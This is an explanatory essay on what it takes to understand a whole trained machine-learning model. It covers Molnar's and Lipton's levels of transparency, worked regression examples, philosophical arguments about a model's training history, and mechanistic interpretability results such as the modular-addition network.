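# Global interpretability: what understanding a whole trained model requires

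## What a trained model is, and what it means to understand all of it

Global interpretability means understanding a trained machine-learning model as a whole, not only why it gave one particular output. Suppose a bank uses such a model to score loan applications. A rejected applicant will want to know what in her application counted against her. A regulator may want to know how the model treats every application the bank could receive, or how the calculation inside the model works.

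Statisticians had this kind of understanding long before AI. Christoph Molnar writes in the introduction to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025) that scientists were fitting linear regression models at the start of the nineteenth century, and that classical statistics usually kept its models simple enough for a researcher to draw a conclusion from a single fitted number. Machine learning prioritized prediction and typically produced more complex models. Research on how to interpret them began to grow rapidly around 2015.

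An early online version of Molnar's textbook claims that a global explanation requires the model, knowledge of the algorithm that produced it, and the data. Whether all three are necessary depends on what each of them is and on what counts as understanding.

### How training produces a model

A model is a function, f, that takes an input and returns an output. The input might be the floor area and number of rooms of a flat, and the output a price. Variables of this sort are the model's input features. For a language model the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. (A chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions because software draws at random from those probabilities. The function itself has not changed.)

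Engineers choose the form of the calculation, which they call the architecture. It leaves certain numbers open, and training fills them in. These numbers are the weights, or parameters. A linear model of flat prices has the form

price = b + w₁ × area + w₂ × rooms

and so has three weights to fill in: b, w₁ and w₂. A neural network has the same ingredients in far greater number, billions of them in a large language model. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, which then serves as an input to neurons further on.

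Training needs a measure of error. This is the loss, a single number that grows as the model's outputs on the training data move away from the desired ones. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. For every weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then starts again. With θ for the complete list of weights, one step is

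θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ, Bₜ)

where Bₜ is the batch of training examples used at step t, ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss on that batch, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Large networks usually train with refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same. When the steps end, the final θ remains, and together with the architecture it fixes f for every possible input.

The whole procedure fits in one line:

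θ = A(D, s)

Here D is the training data, the examples from which the computer set the weights. A is the learning algorithm, which covers the architecture, the loss function, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights, such as gradient descent) and settings such as η. The random seed, s, is a number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. The seed is part of the learning algorithm, but it has its own letter because changing s alone can produce a different model.

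These differences can affect data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, object that the usual methods ignore this randomness, and propose asking how a dataset affects the whole spread of outputs over repeated training runs. *f-INE* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a small neural network on part of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in two configurations that differed only in the order of the first two images of one class. The estimated influence of the first of those images differed greatly between the two. According to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), researchers commonly deal with such noise by retraining several times on the same data, for example five times, and averaging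 the outputs.

Averaging suits some questions and not others. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that a science of AI has to study training itself, distinguishes the question of what would happen if one reshuffled the data and retrained from the question of how each training example affected one specific model. In the notation above, a researcher answers the first by varying s and looking at the resulting range of θ, and the second by holding s fixed and following a single run. Someone who wants to understand a model already in use has one particular θ to explain, and the average over the models that training could have produced may describe none of them well.

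The formula also treats D as complete before training begins. That is true of a fixed archive of flat sales, but not of a system that learns from the results of its own actions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one training example in such a system can change what the learner does next, and therefore the data it receives later. D then has to mean the data that arrived during the run, part of which depends on A and s.

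### One prediction, one part, or the whole

Explanations of a trained model differ in how much of it they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output. A modular explanation accounts for the role of one part, and a global explanation for the model across all inputs of interest. The linear model shows all of them at their easiest. Give it some invented weights:

price = 50,000 + 3,000 × area − 10,000 × rooms

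For a flat of 100 square metres with four rooms, the model predicts a price of 310,000. The local explanation is the sum that gives this price, which is a base of 50,000 plus 300,000 for the area minus 40,000 for the rooms. A modular explanation covers one weight. For instance, the weight on rooms means that an additional room lowers the predicted price by 10,000 if the area stays the same. The global explanation is the whole equation, which we can still picture as a tilted plane when there are only two features.

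The negative weight on rooms makes sense only alongside the weight on area; on its own, it looks like a mistake. Molnar uses a similar case in *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of the early version of his book, to show why even a single weight needs careful interpretation. Larger flats tend to have more rooms, and the weight on area already captures most of what makes a large flat expensive. If buyers prefer bigger rooms, a flat with fewer rooms may well sell for more than another of the same size. Interpreting the weight also requires everything else to stay the same, which often isn't the case for real flats. So although the parts of a linear model are easy to state one at a time, even their meaning depends on the whole model.

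A decision tree makes predictions by asking a series of questions. *Exploration 3.5*, a lesson from an Oregon State University programming course, uses a small tree that predicts whether a day is good for tennis. For a sunny day with normal humidity and strong wind, the tree checks the outlook, then the humidity, and predicts "yes". It doesn't check the wind, so the local explanation of that prediction leaves wind out, although the tree uses wind elsewhere. In the usual textbook version of this example, wind matters only on rainy days, and the tree predicts "yes" for every overcast day. Anyone who knows the rules for sunny, overcast and rainy days knows the entire model. Someone who had studied only sunny days could correctly explain each of those predictions but would wrongly believe that the model ignores wind.

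For a neural network that classifies photographs, a local explanation might mark the pixels that counted most towards the label "wolf". A modular one might describe the images to which a particular neuron responds strongly. A global explanation would have to cover everything the network does with any photograph it might be given. Molnar notes in the *Methods Overview* chapter of his book's third edition that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and he sees no chance of a person following the exact path from input to output. Even a local explanation of a network is therefore nearly always a simplification of the calculation, whereas the local explanation for the flat or the tennis day was the calculation itself.

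A local explanation can be both simpler and more accurate than a global one because it only has to hold over a narrow range, as Molnar observes in *Scope of Interpretability*. The price of a flat may depend on its area in a complicated way over the full range from studio to penthouse, but between 90 and 110 square metres the relation may be nearly linear. Molnar also describes an intermediate scope, which covers a group of predictions. An analyst can treat the group as if it were the complete dataset and apply global methods to it, or explain each prediction separately and combine the results.

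### Molnar's statement and Lipton's three levels

In the same early section, Molnar writes that explaining a model's output globally requires "the trained model, knowledge about the algorithm and the data". He calls this level of understanding "very hard to achieve in practice", chiefly because a person cannot hold more than a handful of weights in short-term memory.

Molnar dropped the sentence from the third edition. The old section is now part of *Methods Overview*, where he no longer lists what a global explanation requires. Instead, he sorts models by whether they are entirely interpretable, interpretable in part, or interpretable only in their individual predictions. He still doubts that models can reach the first level, which he calls "a tough requirement" and a fuzzy one. He would reserve the term "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as a regression with very few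 features or a very short tree, "if at all". The chapter was shortened, and Molnar gives no sign there of having changed his mind, so the omission isn't necessarily a retraction. But anyone who cites the three requirements as the book's current teaching is citing an older text.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses the idea of comprehending a whole model at once. Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called their models interpretable without having agreed on what the word meant. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a finished model without necessarily revealing how it works. He divided transparency into three levels.

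A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton's test is whether someone with the input and the weights could go through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He notes that this can refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction, and the two can differ greatly. A full decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions has over a million end points, but any single prediction takes only twenty answers. Each prediction therefore has a short explanation, even though hardly anyone could hold the whole tree in mind. For this reason, Lipton doesn't call any family of models inherently interpretable. A linear model with very many features, or a very deep tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

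Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too easily. In his example, which resembles Molnar's flats, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

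Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface (the loss as a function of the weights) and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. As long as no feature is a linear combination of the others, least squares yields the same weights θ = A(D, s) from the same data D, whatever the seed s. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning, whose training procedures worked although researchers did not understand how.

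In the master's thesis *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, Honegger (2018) matched these levels with those in Molnar's book. The table adds the wording from the book's third edition.

| Question | *Scope of Interpretability* | Lipton | *Methods Overview* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the algorithm create the model? | Algorithm transparency | Algorithmic transparency | Not among its levels of scope |
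| How does the whole model make predictions? | Global, holistic | Simulatability | Entirely interpretable |
| How do parts of the model affect predictions? | Global, modular | Decomposability | Parts are interpretable |
| Why did the model make this prediction? | Local | Post-hoc explanation, in Honegger's matching | Predictions are interpretable |

Honegger also estimated where simulatability ends. He thought a person of normal cognition could simulate a linear regression on two variables, or a tree two levels deep with four end points. This limit is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it gives a sense of how small a model must be for a person to understand the whole of it without qualification.

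The rows for the training algorithm and the components match well, and the other two match more loosely. Local and post-hoc are different ideas, because the path through the tree explains one tennis prediction without any method applied afterwards, and many post-hoc methods are global. The mismatch in the whole-model row matters more directly for Molnar's statement. To pass Lipton's test for simulatability, a person needs the input, the weights and the rules for combining them. Someone could pass it with a small tree without knowing who trained it or on what data. Molnar's holistic level requires more than carrying out the calculation. It also covers which features matter and how they interact, and he wants it to help people understand how the outcome is distributed given the features.

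### Two readings of a global explanation

Molnar's early paragraph combines two aims. In one sentence he describes global understanding as a view of the model's features and of each learned component, including its weights and structures, which requires understanding the internal computation. Two sentences later he describes it as help in understanding the distribution of the outcome based on the features, which concerns the overall relation between inputs and outputs regardless of how the model computes it. O'Reilly's *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* pursues the second aim. It describes global interpretations as helping people understand the entire relation that the trained model has captured, and says they may be approximate or based on averages.

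It is possible to have a perfect account of the relation and no account of the computation. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, that should return 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are four possible inputs, so anyone can try them all and write down the results: 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1), 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). As a description of behaviour this table is complete. But at least two small networks, each with two neurons, produce it:

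f₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The first network counts how many inputs are on and subtracts a correction when the count reaches two. The second measures how far apart the inputs are. An observer can't tell from the table which network is running. But if the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, the outputs can differ. At (½, ½), the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. Someone who knew the network's formula could work out its output there in advance, but with only the table they would have to guess.

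A version of this can happen with real training data. The journal version of Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical set of photographs in which basketballs are the only orange objects. An image classifier trained on them might learn to label everything orange as a basketball, and it would score well on new photographs of the same kind. "Detects basketballs" and "detects orange" describe the same relation between inputs and outputs on these photographs, but they imply different outputs for a photograph of a pumpkin.

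In practice nobody can write out the full table for a model with more than a few features, so global descriptions of behaviour are usually summaries. Molnar's third edition defines global methods as ones that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Examples include partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies, and permutation feature importance, which measures how much the model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature. Neither requires looking inside the model. A separate line of work studies internal computation. In the chapter *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar gives the example of finding out which concepts individual neurons in an image network react to. Research that pursues such questions down to the details of the calculation is called mechanistic interpretability.

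The same split appears in definitions of interpretability. Molnar's earlier chapter *Interpretability* lists two: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A person who has the table for the two small networks can predict every result correctly without learning anything about the cause.

Molnar opens his third edition with Clever Hans, a horse whose story shows how easily people mistake one kind of knowledge for the other. When asked for the sum of two and five, Hans tapped his hoof seven times, and the crowd concluded that he could add. Investigators later found that he was picking up tiny changes in the questioner's posture and face, and that it mattered whether the questioner knew the answer. The crowd's description fitted the performances it had seen, but it was wrong about the process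 and about what Hans would do with a questioner who did not know the sum. Molnar's machine-learning examples include a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background and a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files. These flaws did not lower the models' performance on the test data, so a developer who checked only the test score would have had no reason to suspect them.

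## Why the weights, the learning algorithm and the data are each said to be needed

*Scope of Interpretability* states the three requirements in one sentence and offers no argument for them. It is possible to construct one from the questions that a person who understands a whole model ought to be able to answer:

1. Someone who understands a whole model can say what it outputs, which inputs matter overall, how it computes, why it came to compute that way, and what a retrained model would do.
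2. The architecture and the weights fix every output and every step of the computation, but they do not reveal what caused the weights to take those values.
3. The learning algorithm determines what kinds of relationship a model can pick up. Which model comes out depends on the data as well.
4. The data show which inputs occur and which tend to occur together. Two algorithms can still turn the same data into different models.
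5. No single ingredient therefore answers all the questions, and for each ingredient there is some question that nobody can answer without it.

It follows that understanding a whole model takes all three.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Someone who thinks that understanding a model only requires understanding its outputs and computation will reject the questions about origins and retraining, and with them most of the reason to care about the learning algorithm and the training data. The final premise can be doubted for a different reason. Since θ = A(D, s), anyone who has the algorithm, the seed and the training data can run the training again and obtain the weights, so in principle the weights aren't needed. The algorithm and data can't be recovered from the weights in the same way, because different combinations of the two can produce the same weights. In practice, few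 people could afford to retrain a large model, and small differences between machines can change the result. The final premise therefore holds only if "needed" means needed by people with limited time and money.

### The same houses, two sets of weights

The negative weight for rooms in the flat-price model above was made up for the example. A small calculation shows how such a weight can arise, and what the weights, the learning algorithm and the data each contribute to explaining it.

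Suppose an estate agent has the size, number of rooms and price of many houses. She standardises each variable, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit always stands for one standard deviation. The constant drops out and leaves

price = w₁ × size + w₂ × rooms

In her data, size and rooms correlate at 0.9, size and price at 0.80, and rooms and price at 0.66. (A correlation of 1 means that two variables have an exact linear relation and rise together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Taken separately, more space and more rooms both go with higher prices.

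Least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared error. For standardised variables they are the solution of two equations:

w₁ + 0.9 × w₂ = 0.80

0.9 × w₁ + w₂ = 0.66

which gives

w₁ = (0.80 − 0.9 × 0.66) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.206 / 0.19 = 1.08

w₂ = (0.66 − 0.9 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.06 / 0.19 = −0.32

The second weight is negative because the number of rooms correlates with price less strongly than house size alone would predict. If rooms mattered only because bigger houses have more of them, the correlation would be 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, but it is 0.66.

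Now let the agent change the algorithm and keep the data. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on large weights, here 0.5 × (w₁² + w₂²). Statisticians often prefer it when features are strongly correlated, since least-squares weights can then swing widely from one sample to the next. The penalty adds 0.5 to the diagonal of the correlation matrix, so the equations become

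1.5 × w₁ + 0.9 × w₂ = 0.80

0.9 × w₁ + 1.5 × w₂ = 0.66

and the weights

w₁ = (1.5 × 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.66) / (1.5² − 0.9²) = 0.606 / 1.44 = 0.42

w₂ = (1.5 × 0.66 − 0.9 × 0.80) / (1.5² − 0.9²) = 0.27 / 1.44 = 0.19

The weight on rooms has changed sign, although the data on the houses are the same. A large positive weight partly offset by a negative one incurs a larger penalty than smaller positive weights on both features. A much milder penalty would also have changed the sign, since any multiplier above about 0.09 makes the weight on rooms positive.

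The two models make similar predictions for most houses in the data, and their predictions correlate at 0.95. For a house with one extra unit of rooms and the 0.9 extra units of size that usually go with it, least squares predicts 0.66 and ridge predicts 0.57. They disagree more about unusual houses. For a house of average size with one extra unit of rooms, least squares predicts a below-average price (−0.32) and ridge predicts an above-average one (+0.19). Least squares fits the training data better, with an average squared error of 0.34 against 0.43, but that alone doesn't show which model would predict better on new houses.

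The data have two roles in the example. As training data, they helped to produce the weights. Had size and rooms correlated at 0.8 instead of 0.9, least squares would have given weights of 0.76 for size and 0.06 for rooms, so neither would have been negative. The data also serve as reference data when the agent asks what the least-squares model does with rooms. If she adds a unit of rooms and holds size fixed, the prediction changes by −0.316. If she lets size change as it does in her data, the prediction changes by −0.316 + 0.9 × 1.084 = +0.66. Both numbers correctly describe the same model. Whether more rooms raise the predicted price depends on what happens to size, and the weights contain no information about how size and rooms vary together.

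### Kinds of transparency and opacity

In philosophy of science, Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) sorts similar questions about scientific software, from climate models to neural networks, by the kind of knowledge that is missing. Creel defines functional transparency as knowledge of the rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of one actual run, on particular hardware and with particular data.

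Creel argues that someone can understand the rules a program follows, its code, or a particular run without understanding the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute and had two standard software packages for computing it. Comparing the packages' results exposed coding errors that the field had overlooked, so people had understood the rules without fully understanding the code. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a balloon-borne telescope, even someone who understood both the rules and the code would need to know about that particular run to locate the fault.

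Machine learning complicates the scheme because, as Creel notes, it involves two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that learning produces. Functional transparency can refer to either. An engineer may be able to write gradient descent on one line and still not know what rules the trained network uses to classify a photograph. Tracing every neuron's response to one photograph would not reveal those rules either. Creel objects to definitions that count a program as transparent when a person can follow a single path from input to output, since the simplest path might immediately return an error message.

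In Creel's neural-network example of run transparency, Google researchers started with an image of random noise and repeatedly changed it so that their network would rate it as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms attached. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. Creel classes this as run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training data. However, the pictures came from the trained network, and the explanation remained a conjecture until someone looked through the training photographs. Creel adds that researchers usually fix such a fault by retraining, perhaps with photographs of dumbbells on their own, because it is hard to tell which neurons to alter.

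Søgaard (2023) makes a single distinction, between the finished network and its origins. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data, according to the definition cited in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026). Søgaard compares the two kinds of explanation to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

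Søgaard argues that the two kinds of opacity have different sources. Size alone can make a model inference-opaque. A naive Bayes classifier, which works from counts of how often each feature occurs in each class, might have a billion weights, far too many for anyone to take in. But each weight is easy to trace back to the data, so the model isn't training-opaque. A network with only two weights is easy to read but can still be training-opaque. If it learned from thousands of examples in a random order that nobody recorded, no one can say how the examples produced the weights. This problem doesn't arise for algorithms that always reach the same result regardless of order, such as least squares.

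Stein and Raidl use a broader term, learning opacity, for not understanding how the weights develop during training. They point out that even a network's designers, who have full access to the process, may not understand it. Having the weights, the learning algorithm and the data therefore doesn't guarantee understanding any of them.

The table sets the questions against the ingredients. "Data" means training data unless the entry says otherwise.

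| Question | Trained model | Learning algorithm | Data | Creel's transparency | Søgaard's opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it output? | Enough, given an input | Not needed | Not needed | Run, if hardware or input may be at fault | Neither; anyone can run the model |
| Which inputs matter overall? | Needed | Not needed | Reference data needed | Functional, for the learned algorithm | Inference |
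| How does it compute? | Enough in principle | Useful as a guide | Useful as a guide | Functional and structural | Inference |
| Why did it come to compute that way? | Needed, as the thing to explain | Needed, with the seed | Needed | Functional, for the learning algorithm; run, for the training run | Training |
| What would a retrained model do? | Not needed | Needed | Needed, with any changes | As in the row above | Training |

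### The objection that history is redundant

A model's architecture and weights determine its output for every input, so two models that share them will always give the same outputs, however they were trained. Someone who already has the weights cannot predict those outputs any better by learning how the weights were produced. The architecture and weights also determine the computation, since each step is arithmetic on the input and the weights. If "understanding" covers only outputs and computation, this objection holds, and the learning algorithm and the data don't belong on Molnar's list.

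It removes less than it may seem to, though. The agent still needs reference data, because her figure of +0.66 depends on a correlation between size and rooms that appears nowhere in the weights. She doesn't need the training data for this, since any suitable collection of houses would do, including one put together after training.

One reply is that some questions about a model are not about its predictions. The ridge model gives a clear case. Its weights, 0.42 and 0.19, came from data in which size and rooms correlated with price at 0.80 and 0.66, together with a penalty. In another town size and rooms might correlate with price at only 0.5896 and 0.5663, and with each other at 0.9 as before. (The extra digits matter because the features are so closely correlated.) Ordinary least squares, with no penalty, then gives

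w₁ = (0.5896 − 0.9 × 0.5663) / 0.19 = 0.42

w₂ = (0.5663 − 0.9 × 0.5896) / 0.19 = 0.19

Apart from rounding, the two towns have the same model, which gives the same price for any house by the same multiplication and addition. But the first town's weights are small because a penalty shrank them, and the second town's are small because size and rooms are weaker predictors of price there. If both towns retrain without a penalty, the first model's weights change to 1.08 and −0.32 and the second model's stay the same. Studying the shared weights could not have revealed this difference. A defender of the objection can fairly say that why the weights are small and how retraining would change them are questions about training, not about the model. Whoever is responsible for the model will still have to answer them.

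Another reply is that the weights contain the whole computation, but people cannot read it there unaided. Researchers have worked out the complete calculation of a few very small networks from their weights, but with billions of weights they need some idea of what to look for. For example, *Scope of Interpretability* notes that someone who knows a model is a convolutional network trained on photographs can expect edge detectors in its lowest layers before looking at any weights. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of learning will "most likely" help with understanding the learned function, since learning produces that function, but they do not demonstrate this. Some researchers go further and regard the training recipe as a better object of study than any one model.

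Knowledge of a model's history can also mislead. Someone who knew only that engineers had trained a classifier to separate wolves from dogs would probably look for detectors of ears and snouts, but Molnar's classifier relied on snow. The history led to a plausible guess, and only tests of the trained model could show that it was wrong. History is therefore useful for studying the computation but not strictly necessary.

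### A network that nobody trained

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a thought experiment that separates a thing from its history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. In the passage that Ruth Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*, Davidson nevertheless denies that Swampman means anything by the sounds he makes, or that he can recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them.

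A similar case can arise with neural networks. Since initial weights are usually random, a network has a tiny chance of starting with exactly the weights that another reached through training. Søgaard uses this case to show that inference-opacity doesn't depend on a network's history, since two identical networks must be equally hard to read. The chance is larger for a very small network. The network f₁ described earlier, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, has nine numbers to set if each of its three neurons, including the output neuron, has two weights and a constant. If a computer picks each number at random from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, it will draw f₁'s exact values on average once in 5⁹ (about two million) attempts.

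The example works only if a single draw produces a network that passes the test. A programmer who kept drawing until one passed would be running a crude learning algorithm, and the weights would then have a history, because the programmer kept them for giving the right answers.

A person could understand a great deal about the network made by chance, even though it has no learning algorithm or training data to consult. She could list its four outputs, follow the whole calculation from its weights and, given a set of inputs, measure how much each one matters. If Molnar's statement means that nobody can understand a model's computation without all three ingredients, this network is a counterexample.

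Biologists have terms for what would still be missing. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) separated functional biologists, who ask how something works, from evolutionary biologists, who ask why it exists. He warned that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and he meant the historical "how come?". His example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. One legitimate cause is that an insect-eating bird would starve there in winter, and another is a genetic constitution that its species acquired through evolution. The immediate trigger is different, such as a fall in temperature or a change in day length. Biologists call triggers and physiology proximate causes, and evolutionary explanations ultimate causes. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a retrospective published fifty years later, stresses that Mayr saw them as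 answers to different questions and not as rivals.

In an interview for Web of Stories, Mayr said that a full explanation of any biological phenomenon requires both its proximate and its evolutionary causes. Molnar's claim has the same form, and both claims depend on what counts as a full explanation. A physiologist can explain a great deal about how a warbler flies without knowing how warblers evolved, and Mayr considered such work indispensable. The chance-made network has a complete proximate explanation, but the only explanation of how it came to have that mechanism is that its weights happened to take those values.

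Mayr also said in the interview that inanimate matter has only one set of causes, which, taken literally, would deny ultimate causes to trained networks too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a reason not to take this literally. Although language models did not evolve, training subjects their weights to a kind of artificial selection, in which the pressure to reduce the loss plays the role that natural selection plays for biological traits. The comparison is imperfect, since gradient descent adjusts one set of weights and does not breed from a population. But it captures the relevant difference from the chance-made network, which is that a trained network has certain weights partly because of what they achieved.

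In 1963 the animal behaviour researcher Niko Tinbergen drew finer distinctions. He asked of any behaviour what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it evolved and what function it serves. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies his scheme to AI and notes that mechanistic interpretability normally concentrates on mechanism. The question about mechanism can be fully answered for the network whose weights were set by chance. The question about development, which for a model concerns its training, has no answer there because the weights have no history. The paper treats evolution as a question about the incentives that shaped the dominant kinds of model. This can be partly answered even for the chance-made network, because engineers had reasons for designing its architecture as they did.

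Function is the most disputed of the four. Millikan holds that a thing's function comes from its history, so Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. When a trained classifier labels a husky as a wolf, it fails at what its training selected it to do, but on Millikan's view a chance-made copy that gives the same label has not failed at anything. Her exception for an observer's interests matters in practice, because a bank that used a chance-made model to decide loan applications would give it a job and could count its mistakes by the bank's own standards.

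The dispute bears on interpretability because researchers make claims about representation, such as that a neuron detects dogs or that part of a language model represents a city. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why correlation alone can't justify such claims. A state that occurs when a dog is present also occurs with certain patterns of reflected light, and perhaps with horses in poor light, so something else must determine which of these it represents. Teleosemantic theories, which Millikan helped to found, appeal to the state's function, which in classic versions comes from history. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explores a version for language models in which an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of the same kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour in the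 past. A model's early training reinforces correct predictions of the next word, while later training may reinforce outputs that a separate reward model rates highly, which can be a different standard. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) likewise ties reference to the right kind of natural history. On this account, if a language model came into existence by chance and printed a correct sentence about Paris, its word "Paris" would refer to nothing.

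If these theories are right, we need to know a model's history to say what its internal states are about, which is one part of explaining how it computes. The theories are contested. Swampman is one of the standard objections, because many people find it hard to believe that an exact copy of a thinking man has no thoughts. Landau and Keren discuss the more moderate position of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content but thinks he would acquire it by dealing with the world and learning from feedback. A network with fixed weights does not learn this way. People might keep using it because it worked, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to give its states content. Landau and Keren also stress that content depends on how later parts of a system use a state, and a researcher can study that in the weights without knowing how the model was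 trained.

Millikan's other argument is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, since copying and selection keep members of a species alike. Swampman resembles Davidson, but general facts about humans don't support predictions about him, because he didn't come about the way humans do. Similarly, two networks trained with the same algorithm on similar data tend to be alike because of their shared origin, so a flaw in one is some evidence of a flaw in the other, though a different seed can make that inference fail. A network produced by chance gives no evidence about other networks, and the next one drawn will almost certainly compute something else. A bank that retrains its credit model every month can't tell from the March weights alone whether a flaw it found in March will return in April.

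## What the weights alone can show

The architecture and weights are the whole program of the bank's March model. Anyone who has them can run the model on any input, record every intermediate value, and change one weight and run it again, which is far more access than physiologists have to a warbler.

A trained network can be compared to compiled software. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions that few people can read, and it discards the programmer's comments and most of the variable names. Engineers can still work out what the program does without the source code or its author. On this view, a trained network is a program in an unfamiliar form, and understanding it takes patient decompiling.

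Reading a network from its weights occasionally works almost perfectly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined a small network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written the network's 20,486 weights directly, without training. The researchers gave these weights and the game's source code to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions, and asked each to translate the network into ordinary Python code without running the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also showed that the network works out which way the ball is moving, predicts where it will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

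This was an easy case, because the network was translated from a program. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and many of those are so large that its units act as on-off switches. A network that learned the game by trial and error has hardly any zero weights, the median size of its weights is 0.08, and nobody planned what its units would do. Recovering a program from a network like that would be a stronger test.

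### Addition on a circle

The best-known success is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 60 and 70 the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The network has one layer and, going by its dimensions, more than 200,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and after long training it answered nearly all the remaining pairs correctly.

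The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the network treats the numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The first part of the network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle. As a runs from 0 to 113, the point goes around the circle k times. The network does this for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 at once.

With k = 14, the number 60 has the coordinates (−0.914, 0.405) and 70 has (−0.468, −0.884). To add the numbers, the network has to add their angles, which it does through two identities from school trigonometry:

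cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = 0.79

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = 0.62

These are also the coordinates of 17. The numbers 130 and 17 differ by 113, which is 14 complete turns around the circle, so they land on the same point. Finding the remainder therefore requires no division.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five values of k. If c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1. The table shows the scores for 60 + 70, simplified by giving all five cosines equal weight.

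| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The last row shows the benefit of using several frequencies. With k = 14 alone, 25 would score almost as high as 17, but the other frequencies lower 25's score.

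Part of the evidence for this account comes from patterns in the weights. A Fourier transform splits a series of numbers into waves of different frequencies. When the researchers applied one to the weights that represent the input numbers, only six of 56 frequencies had appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that maps the neurons to the answer scores consisted almost entirely of a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency.

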